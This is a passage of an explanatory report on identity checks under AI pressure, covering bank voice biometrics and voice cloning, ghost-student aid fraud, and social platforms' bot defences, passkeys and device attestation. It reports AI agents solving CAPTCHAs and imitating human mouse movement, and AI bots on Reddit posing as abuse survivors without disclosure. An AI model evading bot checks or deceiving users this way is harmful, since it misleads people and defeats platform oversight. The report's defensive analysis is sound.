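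By the time Altman spoke, the large cloud companies were already leaving the business. Amazon stopped accepting new Voice ID customers on 20 May 2025 and planned to end the service on 20 May 2026. Mitchell (2025) reports in *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating* that Google removed its Speaker ID product from its website in July 2025. Microsoft planned to retire its Azure Speaker Recognition service on 30 September 2025, according to Bedhiafi (2025), a moderator on the company's support forum.

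Microsoft's other product, Nuance Gatekeeper, mattered more to banks. Nuance had 80 to 90% of the market when Microsoft bought it in 2022. Matt Smallman, a consultant on call-centre security, told Mitchell that Gatekeeper had officially been off sale since July 2024, although companies were still buying it and it had no end date. He was 95% sure it would be gone or look very different within five years.

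These departures had commercial causes too, so they don't necessarily show that voice recognition no longer works. Smallman says Amazon and Google sold cheap, "good enough" products without the synthetic-speech detection that large banks needed. As clones improved, the risk of an embarrassing break-in made it easier for both companies to leave a small market. In Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop*, another consultant, Simon Marchand, blames Amazon's lack of expertise and investment. Amazon referred its customers to Pindrop, a specialist in voice authentication, and let them take their voiceprints with them.

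Some of the institutions in the 2023 tests still use voice recognition. Services Australia still offers it with the same fixed phrase, and its voiceprint page, updated on 9 November 2026, gives nearly the same assurance that the system can spot an impostor. The tax office still enrols callers, asking for a tax file number or business number and a date of birth, according to ATO's *Privacy notice voice biometrics* (2026). Lloyds Bank's *Voice ID*, an undated page, invites customers to sign up.

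### Why the calling number doesn't help much

A bank could also check that the call comes from the number on the customer's file, but the calling side supplies the number that the bank sees. Businesses can have honest reasons to choose that number, as when a hospital with hundreds of lines wants every call to show its main switchboard. For decades, phone companies mostly passed these numbers along without checking them, so a fraudster anywhere could make a call appear to come from a customer's phone.

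Phone companies in the United States and Canada now sign caller numbers, under a system called STIR/SHAKEN. The company where a call begins attaches a digital signature, and the company that delivers the call checks that nobody has changed the number on the way. The signature includes one of three grades:

| Grade | What the first phone company vouches for |
|---|---|
| A | It knows the caller's account and that the account may use this number |
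| B | It knows the account, but not whether it may use this number |
| C | It knows only where the call entered its network, as with many calls from abroad |

Grade A makes it much harder to fake a call from somebody else's number. But many legitimate calls arrive with a lower grade or no signature, partly because older phone equipment can't transmit signatures. A bank that refused all of these calls would turn away real customers.

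Even grade A doesn't show who is speaking. A fraudster can get an A after a SIM swap, because the phone company's records then link the victim's number to the fraudster's SIM card. A relative calling from the customer's phone can get one too.

Smallman thinks phone companies could do more, because they can tell which device and SIM card a call comes from but generally don't share this with banks. If they did, a bank could see that a call came from the customer's usual phone, or that the SIM card had changed the day before. This would catch a fraudster who calls from a computer with a perfect clone of the customer's voice, but not one who has the customer's phone. A fraudster would then have to steal a phone for every account.

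### Voice as one factor among several

People who defend voiceprints argue that a voice is useful alongside other evidence, and rarely claim that it is enough by itself. Lloyds made this argument in 2023, and Mitchell repeats it. Whether it is right depends on which other checks the bank combines with the voice check, and which it drops in exchange.

Suppose a fraudster has bought a stolen file with a customer's date of birth, address and mother's maiden name. Security questions would hardly stop him. If a clone of the customer's voice passes the voice check 10% of the time and the bank blocks the account after three failures, he gets in about 27% of the time. With three guesses at a four-digit PIN, he would get in only 0.03% of the time. The voice check is much better against him than the questions but far worse than the PIN, unless he tricks the customer into revealing the PIN.

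Lloyds may therefore be right that Voice ID is safer than security questions. The bank reported a fall in fraud, which fits that claim, but it didn't publish figures. Centrelink's arrangement is harder to defend. Services Australia tells customers that with a voiceprint they don't need a PIN or answers to security questions. A thief who has a customer's voice and their customer number, which is printed on letters, therefore faces few other checks.

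Adding a voice check is more secure if the bank also keeps the PIN. Say fraudsters have tricked 5% of customers into giving up their PINs. The voice check would cut the share of accounts they can get into from 5% to about 1.4%. But scammers may get both the PIN and the voice, because they can record a customer while talking them into giving up the PIN over the phone. Kassis and Hengartner estimated that a good clone needs about 15 minutes of speech, but noted that some methods needed only five seconds and still fooled human listeners half the time.

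AI also threatens other layers of security. PYMNTS's *Banks Rethink Identity Checks as AI Fakes Voices and Faces* (2026) warns that AI is learning to imitate customers' behaviour as well as their voices and faces, for example by typing at an ordinary pace. A new layer helps more if the fraudster has to obtain something different to beat it, such as the customer's actual phone, than if it only adds a second kind of recording that AI can imitate.

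A customer can replace a stolen PIN in minutes, but can't replace their voice if hours of their speech are online. A detector that rejects all synthetic speech would also shut out customers who have lost their voice and speak through a computer, so the bank needs to give them another way in that is just as secure.

Smallman worries more about calls in the other direction, in which a fraudster phones a customer, pretends to work for the bank, and persuades them to hand over their details or approve a payment. *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* (McConvey, October 2026) reported that fraudsters had taken €95 million from the Italian bank Fideuram by impersonating people with AI. A voiceprint check on calls to the bank can't protect a customer who believes the fraudster, because if the customer then phones the bank to approve the payment, the voice, the PIN and the phone are all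 genuine.

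## Student aid in the United States: applicants who do not exist

Student loan fraud can be harder to notice than theft from a bank account, because few people look out for debts they never took on. Around the start of 2026, a 33-year-old man in Wisconsin found out that someone had enrolled at a college in his name and applied for about $10,000 in student loans. By February the unpaid loan was threatening his credit record, according to *Inside the growing student loan fraud scam* (Blake, 2026).

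American officials call these enrolments ghost students. A ghost student has a name, a date of birth and a place in a class, but nobody is there to learn. Sometimes the identity is invented, but often it belongs to a real person who doesn't know they have been enrolled.

### From a stolen name to a refund

The US government offers students loans and Pell Grants. The grants go to people on low incomes and normally don't have to be repaid. Students apply for both on one form, the Free Application for Federal Student Aid (FAFSA). The money goes first to the college, which keeps what it is owed for tuition and fees and passes the rest to the student for living costs.

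Fraud rings pick community colleges because low tuition leaves more of the grant to refund, according to *FAFSA Fraud Detection Details Released* from NCAN, a network of groups that help students get to college. In an invented example, a $3,000 grant leaves $2,400 to steal at a college that charges $600, but nothing at one that charges $3,000.

The fraud starts with someone's personal details, which criminals sometimes buy online. Blake lists these as a name, Social Security number, date of birth, address, phone number and high school. The government issues Social Security numbers to track people's earnings and pensions, but lenders and public agencies came to use them as proof of identity, much as websites did with phone numbers.

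A benefits office has two cheap ways to test these details. In a database check, it compares the name, date of birth and number with official or credit records. In a knowledge-based check, it asks for something only the right person should know, such as a former address. Both made sense when personal details were hard to collect. But a complete stolen file will pass a database check, as it would a bank's register lookup, and may well contain the answers to the knowledge-based questions too.

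Fraudsters also choose victims with these checks in mind. TechSpot's *"Ghost students" stole millions in federal aid* (2026) reports that they prefer people who went straight from high school to work, because the Education Department has no college record to compare with the application. But less careful fraud has also succeeded. The U.S. Department of Education (2025) found that more than $30 million had been paid out in the names of dead people, which a check against up-to-date death records should have prevented.

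The college also sees each applicant's phone number. Staff at one college traced more than 400 aid applications to a handful of numbers, according to Fortune (2025). A more careful gang could rent more numbers for cents. It could also rent home IP addresses, like the people who sent false unemployment claims through hijacked home connections.

The ghost student then has to stay enrolled until the money arrives, so some fraudsters submit homework to keep the college from dropping the student (Fortune, 2025). The last credential needed is a bank account, where the college sends the refund. The US Justice Department says dozens of Americans have opened accounts to receive this money for the fraudsters, so the account often belongs to a real person who has lent it or rented it out.

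| Step | Credential | What a successful check shows | What the government or college takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid application | Name, date of birth, Social Security number | The details belong to one real person | That the applicant is that person |
| College application | Phone number | Someone can answer it | That it isn't shared with hundreds of other applicants |
| Online classes | IP address | Traffic came through that connection | That the student is there |
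| Refund | Bank account | A bank accepted the account holder | That the account holder is the student |

Colleges used to have a much better check, though they didn't think of it as one: students came to class in person. They lost that check when the pandemic moved classes online. The Education Department says the previous administration required fewer than 1% of students to verify their identity, which left colleges to find fake students themselves.

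### Suspicions, losses and charges

California has 116 community colleges, and nearly all applicants go through one state website. In 2021 the chancellor's office, which oversees the system, estimated that about 20% of applicants were likely fake. Its estimate was 25% by January 2024 and around 34% for 2024 as a whole. Blake gives 31.4% for 2024.

These applications looked suspicious, but nobody has proved each one false. John Hetts, who leads the office's data team, told CalMatters (2025) that the 34% were "all the ones that are stopped". Many others got through. Piedmont Exedra's *California community colleges crack down on fake students stealing financial aid* reports that the Los Rios district around Sacramento suspected 64% of its applications in early 2025, after the state had screened them. Good Morning America reports that a 50-person online class at a San Jose college district filled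 within minutes, with 100 people on its waiting list, and that the district later found only six of the students were real.

An Associated Press analysis of the colleges' fraud reports, published by Fortune (2025), found 1.2 million fraudulent applications in 2024. These led to 223,000 suspected fake enrolments and at least $11.1 million in stolen aid that the colleges couldn't recover, or about $9 per application and $50 per suspected enrolment. Most attempts earned the thieves nothing, but the fraud still took up a very large number of places in classes.

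National figures need the same care. In October 2026 officials said the Education Department had identified more than 830,000 "potentially fraudulent" student aid accounts, and that losses would come close to $130 million if every one turned out to be a ghost student. A month later Blake's article reported 830,000 fraudulent accounts and more than $130 million stolen, attributing both figures to an FBI official. It left out that the accounts were only potentially fraudulent and that the loss estimate assumed all of them were ghost students. The FBI had identified a little over $32 million in losses from these schemes, though it believes the real total is substantially higher.

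Other totals cover different things. The Education Department counted nearly $90 million in aid paid out through fraud. The Week's *'Ghost students' are stealing millions in student aid* reports that the department's inspector general's office put ghost student fraud at more than $350 million over five years, and that an official said this included only fraud the office knew about and had adjudicated. The $350 million figure seems the best guide to established fraud because it rests on finished cases, but it is a minimum, since many schemes will never reach an investigator.

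Prosecutors have only begun to work through the suspected accounts. ABC News' *Feds charge 5 people as part of alleged sprawling 'ghost students' probe* (2026) describes the first charges from Operation Ghostbusters, a national investigation. Five people in Nebraska, Virginia and New Jersey allegedly conspired with foreigners to take a combined $2.9 million in apparently unrelated schemes. The Nebraska suspect pleaded not guilty. McClallen's *Operation Ghostbusters* (2026) reports that Kenyan police arrested five more people in early December over an alleged $1.8 million fraud. *Two Detroiters Charged with Stealing Over $12 Million*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Michigan, announced complaints in two other cases, against people whose alleged schemes were unrelated.

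### Who does the homework

The best evidence of AI use comes from Operation Ghostbusters. According to TechSpot, AI filled in applications, did coursework and in some cases made it look as if someone was attending online lessons. Colin McDonald, who heads the Justice Department's fraud division, said a ghost student can seem to be finishing the course. His account deserves some weight because he has access to the evidence, but no court has tested it yet.

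The Education Department has blamed "AI bots pretending to be students" and says more than $40 million went to companies using bots disguised as students, but it has not explained how it knew that AI was involved. A bot can be a simple script that types the same details into a form repeatedly. Ordinary software could fill in forms long before language models existed, although Blake credits AI with cutting the time to complete an application from 20 or 30 minutes to a few seconds. California already suspected a fifth of its applicants in 2021, before ChatGPT came out.

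Fraudsters did not always need AI to do the coursework. In an earlier case, US authorities alleged that a man had paid writers to do students' work and tried to hide the writers' IP addresses, so that the university wouldn't see several students sharing one. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, an Indiana woman tried for almost a decade to defraud the Education Department of nearly $1 million. She enrolled accomplices at cheap online colleges under their own names and Social Security numbers. A court ordered her to pay back $348,148. An identity check would have done little to stop her, because each accomplice could have shown a genuine driver's licence.

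AI probably helped fraudsters mainly by lowering their labour costs, which can be roughly estimated from California's figures. Suppose a fraudster pays someone $15 an hour. An application that takes 20 to 30 minutes then costs $5 to $7.50 in wages, most of the $9 it earns on average. Software cuts that cost to almost nothing. Coursework is more expensive still. The average suspected enrolment earned $50, which pays for little more than three hours of homework, far less than a college course requires. In the cost model, paying a person to do it would have made m (the cost of running the account) larger than v (what the account earns). A language model can do the same homework for very little.

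The amounts vary widely around these averages, though. One Operation Ghostbusters defendant allegedly received more than 700 refunds worth about $1.44 million, or roughly $2,060 each. For refunds that large, it could be worth paying a person to write some essays. AI therefore helps most when a fraudster has thousands of ghost students and can't tell which will get paid, because it can keep them all enrolled. The $11.1 million excludes stolen money that colleges later recovered, so the thieves may have initially taken more.

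The calculation also suggests why California considered an application fee. The colleges' governing board voted to explore charging up to $10, slightly more than the average fraudulent application earned in 2024, so a fee might have wiped out the profit from sending them in bulk. But all honest applicants would have had to pay too, including people too poor to pay tuition, and fraudsters could have used stolen cards. The chancellor's office dropped the idea because fraud was falling and other measures seemed to work, according to Mountain View Voice.

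One of those measures was an AI model that colleges used to detect fake students. *How California community colleges are using AI to battle financial aid fraud* (Burke, 2025) reports that about 80 colleges were using the model or about to, and that it looks for shared phone numbers, odd combinations of courses and even unusual ages. These signs come from running many fake students at once, so they can remain useful even when each student's essays are convincing. But real students can show them too, since siblings may share a phone and adults returning to college often choose odd combinations of courses. *Inside California community colleges' persistent struggle to stamp out financial aid fraud* (Burke and Willis, 2026) reports that by May 2026 fraud was below its peak, but scammers were still taking hundreds of thousands of dollars a month.

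### Showing a face to get a grant

In June 2025 the Education Department told colleges to check the identity of certain first-time applicants, an estimated 125,000 people that summer. Each had to show valid government photo ID to a member of staff, in person or on a live video call, and colleges had to keep a copy, according to Biometric Update. The checks restored some of the face-to-face contact that colleges had lost when classes moved online, and staff could notice if the same person applied twice. Good Morning America published a picture of a man who had applied online to a Maryland college with several different IDs.

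A video call takes staff time, so the department moved the first check into the aid form itself on 26 April 2026. Federal Student Aid's *FAFSA Real-Time Fraud Detection* (2026), from the office that runs the aid programmes, explains that software now assesses every applicant and puts them in one of four groups:

| Risk | What happens to the applicant |
|---|---|
| Low | Nothing more |
| Moderate | The form goes through, with a note that suggests the college might want to check |
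| High | The applicant must photograph an ID and take a picture of themselves on a live camera |
| Highest | The system rejects the form and offers no online check |

An applicant who fails or doesn't finish the camera check can still submit the form, but the system rejects it until a college confirms the person's identity. The department also ran the software on forms already submitted for 2026–27 and selected about 300,000 for colleges to check.

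Asking only suspicious applicants for ID is sensible because everyone else gets through quickly. But a fraudster who is asked for ID can try to fool the camera with an altered selfie or document, as others did at ABN AMRO and in Hong Kong. Fraudsters could also learn what kinds of application the software rates as low risk and submit those to avoid the ID check.

Congress may make these checks permanent. In June the House of Representatives voted 249 to 172 for a bill that would require every form to be screened for fraud. Colleges would have to check a flagged student's identity in person or by live video before giving them any money. Under the current system, flagged students only have to pass the automated camera check.

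### What the savings figures count

The U.S. Department of Education announced in December 2025 that it had prevented more than $1 billion in fraud that year. Its *Victories for American Taxpayers* (April 2026) lists the savings by state, with California first at $171 million. Neither press release explains how the department calculated the savings. California's colleges lost at least $11.1 million in 2024, when fraud was near its worst, and the savings the department claims for the state are about fifteen times that amount.

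Gimborys, in *ED's recent efforts prevent $212M in student aid fraud*, reports a later total of more than $2 billion, which includes aid for applicants whom colleges would have caught anyway. This explains some of the gap. In those cases, the government's check saved some staff time but did not prevent any additional loss of aid.

The department says the 2026 screening rejected more than 53,000 fraudulent forms and so saved more than $212 million. That is about $4,000 per form, a plausible amount of aid for one student, but the department seems to have assumed that every rejected form would have led to a payment. The Justice Department's estimate for the 830,000 suspect accounts works out to only about $157 each. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since someone can open an account and never finish the form, but the 25-fold gap suggests that the savings figure measures what fraudsters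 asked for rather than what they would have received.

The 53,000 may not all be fraudsters either. The system also rejects people who can't or won't complete the camera check, and the records don't show whether someone who gave up halfway was an honest student or a thief.

### Honest applicants who fail

Federal Student Aid expects only a small number of legitimate students to have trouble. According to its *Real-Time FAFSA Fraud Detection and Identity Confirmation* (2026), students need an acceptable ID and a phone or tablet with a camera. The device can belong to a parent or counsellor, but it can't be a laptop. Students have a short time to fetch the ID and can't pause and come back the next day. Those in prison and at foreign colleges have to go through the same process if the software flags them.

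A student who fails the identity check can ask the college for help. The college must offer a check in person or by video if it has admitted the student, but it doesn't have to help someone it hasn't admitted. A student who applies to several colleges may have to prove their identity more than once, because colleges can accept each other's checks but don't have to.

Colleges have a financial reason to be suspicious of applicants. Unlike a phone operator whose SIM cards end up in a SIM farm, a college that pays aid to a student who turns out to be fake has to return the money, even if nothing looked wrong at the time. When a college wrongly refuses an honest student, most of the harm falls on the student.

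Real people fail checks of this kind fairly often. In a study published in 2024, the US General Services Administration, which provides technology to other agencies, recruited 3,991 people to test five commercial products that compare a selfie with an ID. One product that worked about equally well for all demographic groups still rejected roughly one genuine user in ten. Another rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than others. The student aid check may do better or worse than these products.

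The GSA also runs Login.gov, which lets people use one account and one identity check for many government websites. In 2023 its inspector general reported that the GSA had misled other agencies that relied on Login.gov to verify identities. It had told them that the service met a NIST standard that required a physical or biometric comparison, such as a face match, when Login.gov did no such comparison.

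During the pandemic, many states hired ID.me, a private company, to check people claiming unemployment benefits, and its checks included comparing faces. People who failed could video-call its staff, but a congressional investigation in 2022 found that some waited hours. A delay like that can harm someone with no income as much as a refusal would.

Even a system that makes very few mistakes can reject many honest people. Suppose 10 million people apply for aid, and the software flags 95% of fake applicants and 1% of honest ones. Of those flagged, 95% of the fakes and 10% of the honest applicants then fail the camera check or give up. The 10% is close to the GSA result above, and the other rates are invented. Only one honest applicant in a thousand is rejected, but that is up to 10,000 people.

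| Share of applications that are fake | Fakes refused | Honest people refused | Honest share of all refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,707,500 | 7,000 | 0.3% |
| 2% | 180,500 | 9,800 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 9,025 | 9,990 | 53% |

In the middle row, the department would be right to say that the vast majority of rejected forms are fraudulent, but nearly 10,000 real students would lose their aid, at least for a while. In the bottom row, most fraudsters have given up, perhaps because the screening worked. The software is as accurate as before, but more than half of the applicants it rejects are honest. Federal Student Aid has told colleges that they shouldn't need to act on most rejections. That advice is reasonable while nearly all rejected applicants are fake, but it would become harmful if fraud fell to the level in the bottom row.

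In this example, the first stage spares most applicants the camera check. If all 10 million had to take it and 10% of the honest ones failed, nearly a million honest applicants would go without aid. California is moving towards checking everyone, since identity verification for its community colleges was due to become mandatory on 1 July 2026. If the 1.2 million fraudulent applications in 2024 were 34% of the total, about 2.3 million were honest, and each 1% of those lost to failed or abandoned checks would be about 23,000 applications. The California State Auditor has been asked to examine whether the colleges' anti-fraud tools could deny admission to legitimate students, and how those students can prove who they are.

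When a college confirms that a rejected applicant is real, it records this in the Education Department's system, so the department could already publish how often this happens alongside its savings. The count would still miss students who saw the rejection and never called the college. To find them, someone would have to contact a random sample of the people named on rejected forms, using contact details from another source, because a fraudster would have put their own on the form.

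## Social platforms: sign-ups by AI agents

Social platforms ask new users for much less information than banks or colleges do. They usually don't have to know anyone's name, and many of their users want to stay anonymous. So for years they tried to judge from a few seconds of behaviour whether a visitor was a person or a program, and paid little attention to who the visitor was.

### Puzzles, mouse movements and browser tests

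The best-known test is the CAPTCHA, a task meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Communications of the ACM's *Verification Systems Face an Identity Crisis* traces it to 1997, when the search engine AltaVista made visitors type blurred and distorted letters. In later versions, people pick out the traffic signals in a set of photos or line up objects.

Other tests run in the background. A site can record how a visitor types and moves the mouse. People's cursors curve, slow down and overshoot, while a simple script jumps straight to the button. The site can also send a small program to check whether the browser draws graphics, stores cookies and runs code in the usual way, because simple bots often skip these steps.

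These tests also mistake some people for bots. Mauro Migliardi of the University of Padua told Communications of the ACM that people who clear everything for privacy look like machines. People who respond slowly because of a disability can have the same problem.

Behavioural tests also do little to limit how many accounts one person opens, since attackers can cheaply hire people to solve the puzzles. Platforms added phone and IP checks partly for this reason. Even a cheap texted code costs an attacker far more than a solved puzzle, and a limit on sign-ups per address slows down anyone using a single connection. Once software can pass the behavioural tests, platforms must rely mostly on phone numbers and IP addresses at sign-up, and attackers can rent both for cents.

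### How well AI agents solve the puzzles

Early research on breaking CAPTCHAs used programs built for one kind of distorted text or image. An AI agent can look at any web page and decide where to click. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) tested browsing agents on one puzzle of each type. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles, and the best agent, which used OpenAI's o3 model, solved 40%. Another agent solved 5%, at a cost of $94.60.

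A year later, *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models on ten types of puzzle. Each model saw the page, clicked or dragged, saw the result, and repeated this until it submitted an answer or ran out of time or moves. The table shows how often six of them solved ordinary puzzles with nothing else on the page.

| Model | Distorted text | Lining up a slider | Clicking icons in order | Restoring tiles | Average, all ten types |
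|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 98% | 56% | 97% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 92% | 28% | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 69% | 25% | 37% | 70% |
| Grok 4 | 98% | 34% | 33% | 15% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 48% | 22% | 0% | 35% |
| Qwen-Max | 56% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 9% |

Distorted text, the original CAPTCHA, no longer stops any of the top five models. All five still had difficulty clicking icons in order, but a low success rate doesn't necessarily protect a site, because a bot can keep trying. If the site gave it a new icon puzzle each time, GPT-5.4 would need about four tries on average to pass. The site could lock out visitors after two failures, but that would also lock out people who are bad at puzzles.

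The agents did worse when the researchers added clutter to the page, and also when a correct answer counted only if the recorded clicks and drags fitted a real attempt at the puzzle. Under that rule, an agent that got 90% of answers right, with believable movements on 70% of those, would pass 63% of the time. Real sites may also check things this test left out, such as the visitor's IP address, so Claude's 90% isn't the share of real websites it could get past. But Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all released stronger models since then.

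The background tests have weakened too. Migliardi says that AI can now imitate natural mouse and keyboard movements. An agent that controls an ordinary browser can pass the browser test even more easily, because the browser is real.

### What moderators and users notice

An experiment on Reddit suggests that once an AI agent gets through sign-up, other users often won't recognise it from what it writes. Researchers at the University of Zurich spent several months posting AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a forum with 3.8 million users, without saying that AI had written them. The researchers themselves notified the forum's moderators, as part of a planned disclosure (Ho, 2025). By then the bots had posted more than 1,700 comments, some posing as abuse survivors, according to Nana Bianca's *Reddit will tighten verification to keep out human-like AI bots*.

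This study of persuasion gives no detection rate, because nobody asked readers to guess which accounts were AI. The software developer Willison (2025) also doubts that it fairly compared AI with human debaters, because the bots could invent personal stories. People who invent stories may also argue better than people who stick to the truth. This also matters for platforms, because a human could have told the same false stories and passed any test of being human.

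Digg, a site where users vote on links, had much more trouble with bots when it relaunched in early 2026. Spammers arrived within hours because Google still gave weight to links from Digg, according to the chief executive's memo in Slashdot's *Digg Relaunch Fails* (2026). Chowdhry (2026), in *Digg*, reports that the company banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own tools and outside vendors, but still couldn't trust its votes. It closed the open beta in March and cut most of its staff.

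Digg's chief executive blamed both sophisticated AI agents and simpler automated accounts. But link spam is much older than AI agents, so it's hard to tell how many of the bots needed AI. Reuters reports that Digg had also failed to find a place in the market against established platforms, so the bots made an already weak business worse.

### What Reddit asks for

On 25 March 2026, twelve days after Digg's announcement, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, published new rules on bots. Reddit was already removing about 100,000 bot accounts a day, according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026). The new rules added a check for accounts that Reddit suspects are bots.

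Reddit looks for signs of automation, such as posting too fast, and asks the suspected accounts to confirm that a person is behind them. Most users never see this check. Reddit may restrict accounts that fail it. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that Reddit started with passkeys and Face ID, Apple's face recognition. It was also considering World ID, which scans people's irises, and had discussed using it with the company behind it in 2025, according to *Reddit in talks to embrace Sam Altman’s iris-scanning Orb to verify users* (Albergotti, 2025). Reddit uses government ID only where the law requires it, as in Britain and Australia.

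A passkey is a secret key that a phone, computer or password manager stores for one account. Reddit sends the device a random number, and the device asks its owner for a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, then signs the number with the key. Reddit checks the signature and never receives the fingerprint or face scan. That should reassure some people who dislike face scans, but Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem* (2026) reports that Reddit's co-founder Alexis Ohanian wrote that he didn't know how to sell the idea to its users.

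Reddit admits that a passkey shows only that "a human probably did something", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*. Even that depends on software on the user's side accurately reporting a touch or glance, and a malicious program could report one that never happened.

An attacker could also pay a person to confirm the accounts. Someone earning $15 an hour who confirmed one account every ten seconds would confirm 360 an hour, at about four cents each. The attacker would have to pay only for the accounts that Reddit had flagged.

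Reddit allows automated accounts that follow its rules. It asks developers to register them and puts an "App" label on their profiles. It also encourages people to keep separate accounts for automation and personal use, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Without separate accounts, the label could mislead, because a moderator who writes every comment by hand but uses a script for routine work might get it for the whole account. A person who posts only AI-written text gets no label, because Reddit lets each community set its own rules on AI-written text.

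Many users liked the labels but said they would leave if Reddit made ID checks mandatory. Others worried about mistakes. One said Instagram had wrongly flagged her as a bot and didn't restore her account even after she sent videos of herself. She also said she couldn't find a human to appeal to. Reddit had about 121 million daily users at the end of 2025, so wrongly flagging one in a thousand would affect about 121,000 people. Reddit also planned to treat users' accusations as a sign that an account is a bot, and PPC Land reports fears that people would use this to harass anyone with unpopular views. Huffman's post described no specific protection against that.

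*X adds liveness check to counter bots* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that since October X has also asked accounts it suspects are bots for a selfie video, Face ID or Touch ID. X plans to let people wave a hand at the camera instead. A wave reveals less about a person than a selfie, but someone who can feed a fake video of a face into the check can probably do the same with a hand.

According to *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real* (Clarke, 2026), Instagram now recommends AI-generated influencer profiles less often if their operators don't disclose the use of AI. The person who runs such a profile could easily pass X's check, because only the face in the pictures is fake.

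At the end of October Reddit went further and announced that it would become mainly a site for people who log in, partly to stop bots from copying its content. Fischer (2026) reports in *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search* that users still won't have to give their real names, and that visitors from search engines will still see the page they clicked on. Reddit says most unauthorised copying happens on public pages. Requiring a login for more of them would give the copiers a new reason to open accounts, so Reddit may have to check readers as well as writers.

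### Owning an account and operating it

Huffman wants "a real, live human behind the accounts" on Reddit. That person could own the account, meaning they opened it and are responsible for what it does, or operate it, meaning they read the pages and press the buttons themselves. A passkey, a phone number or even a passport can at best show who owns an account, not who operates it afterwards.

Ari Juels of Cornell University helped design a system that uses existing documents to give each person one anonymous ID. He told Communications of the ACM that the system can't ensure that a person rather than an AI is acting, but that it does make the ID's owner more accountable.

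In some cases, it is enough to know who is accountable for an account. Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to buy two concert tickets through her account. The seller needs to know who is paying and whether she has reached her ticket limit, and it can check both without knowing whether she or the agent clicked. A CAPTCHA would block her purchase for no good reason. It would be unfair if agents bought every ticket before anyone else could load the page, but the seller could solve that with a lottery instead of a ban on agents.

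Suppose a man opens ten accounts, confirms each one with his fingerprint and lends them to a spammer. Again a person owns the accounts and software operates them. If Reddit repeats the check, the man can touch his phone again. This is like the stooge bank accounts in Hong Kong. Frequent checks would take more of his time and so raise his price, but they would also annoy honest users. A limit of one account per person would help more, because he would have only one to lend.

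A third person owns fifty automated accounts that post train delays for fifty cities, all with Reddit's App label. They deceive nobody, but a strict rule of one human per account would ban them. Letting them vote would be a problem, because their owner would have fifty votes. The platform could let them post freely but not vote.

All three owners could pass Reddit's check, so it can't separate the ticket buyer or the train bots from the spam accounts. The three cases differ in whether the owner has been open about the software and in how many votes, tickets or posts one owner can get.

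### Signed agents and devices that vouch for people

The ticket seller still has to recognise the woman's agent. One proposed standard, Web Bot Auth, lets software identify itself. The company that runs the agent publishes a public key and keeps the matching secret key, which the agent uses to sign each request. The website checks the signature with the public key, so a stranger can't forge it. The signature also covers the website's address and an expiry time, so a stranger can't reuse it on another site or after it expires.

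Visa has built a system for shopping agents on top of this standard. Merchants can use it to recognise registered agents and connect them to their customers, according to *aCAPTCHA* (2026), a paper about a test that only capable AI agents should pass.

A signature identifies the company behind the agent, but the agent's instructions could still be dishonest, and a bot that poses as a person won't sign. So signing mainly helps websites let honest agents in. It also gives power to whoever keeps the list of accepted agents. If big shops accept only agents on Visa's list, for example, a customer who has built her own agent can't use it there. Public registries on a blockchain might avoid a single gatekeeper, but *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that only two of 13 such standards for AI agents were final.

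Another approach is to use a person's device as evidence about them. In device attestation, a chip in the phone holds a key that the manufacturer can vouch for, and uses it to sign a statement that the phone is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its software. This makes it much harder to fake a fingerprint check with software, and an attacker then needs real phones.

That can be expensive if the platform also limits how many accounts each phone can confirm. In a hypothetical example, if a used phone costs $60 and can confirm three accounts, each account costs $20, far more than a text-message code. An attacker could lower the cost per account by using the same phone on many platforms, as SIM farms do with SIM cards.

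Google has a limit of this kind. Its *Take steps to gain access to certain features and services* warns that a device can be used too many times for verification, and suggests using another device, borrowing one from a friend or relative, or switching to a text-message code. Borrowing helps honest people who share a phone, but it means the phone's owner may not be the account's owner. The text-message option lets an attacker go back to paying cents for verification.

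An ordinary attestation could also let websites track a phone from site to site, which anonymous tokens avoid. Apple's *About Automatic Verification* describes a feature that uses such tokens to replace CAPTCHAs for people signed in to an Apple Account on their device. When a website asks for a token, Apple confirms that the device and account are in order, and a separate company, the token issuer, signs the token without seeing it. The device then sends the signed token to the website.

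A small example shows how an issuer can sign something without seeing it. Suppose the issuer signs a number by raising it to a secret power, 7, and keeping the remainder after dividing by 33. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the public power, 3, and again taking the remainder after dividing by 33, which gives back the original number.

The phone needs a signature on the number 5 without revealing it. It picks a random number, 2, and multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 33. The issuer sees only the 7, signs it and returns 28. The phone divides 28 by 2 to get 14, the signature the issuer would have given for 5. The website can check the signature because 14³ is 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. But if the issuer later sees the 5 and the 14, it can't connect them to the phone that sent the 7. Real tokens use numbers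 hundreds of digits long.

Apple's token shows a website that Apple vouches for the visitor's device, but not whose device it is or whether a person is using it. An AI agent running on the owner's laptop gets the same token as the owner does.

Apple gains the power to decide which devices and accounts get a token. Someone with an old phone or unusual software still gets a CAPTCHA, which is only a nuisance. But if websites drop CAPTCHAs because AI can solve them, that person may be unable to get access.

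*Passkeys are a trap. Do not use them*, a post by the pseudonymous blogger The Hack (2026), similarly argues that passkeys let websites gradually take away people's control over their own logins. It also notes that no consumer group belongs to the industry alliance that invented them. The post is one-sided, but the risk is real. A website that demands attestation can refuse passkeys from any software it hasn't approved, and a platform that wants to be sure a finger touched a phone has a good reason to demand attestation.

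### Judging conduct instead

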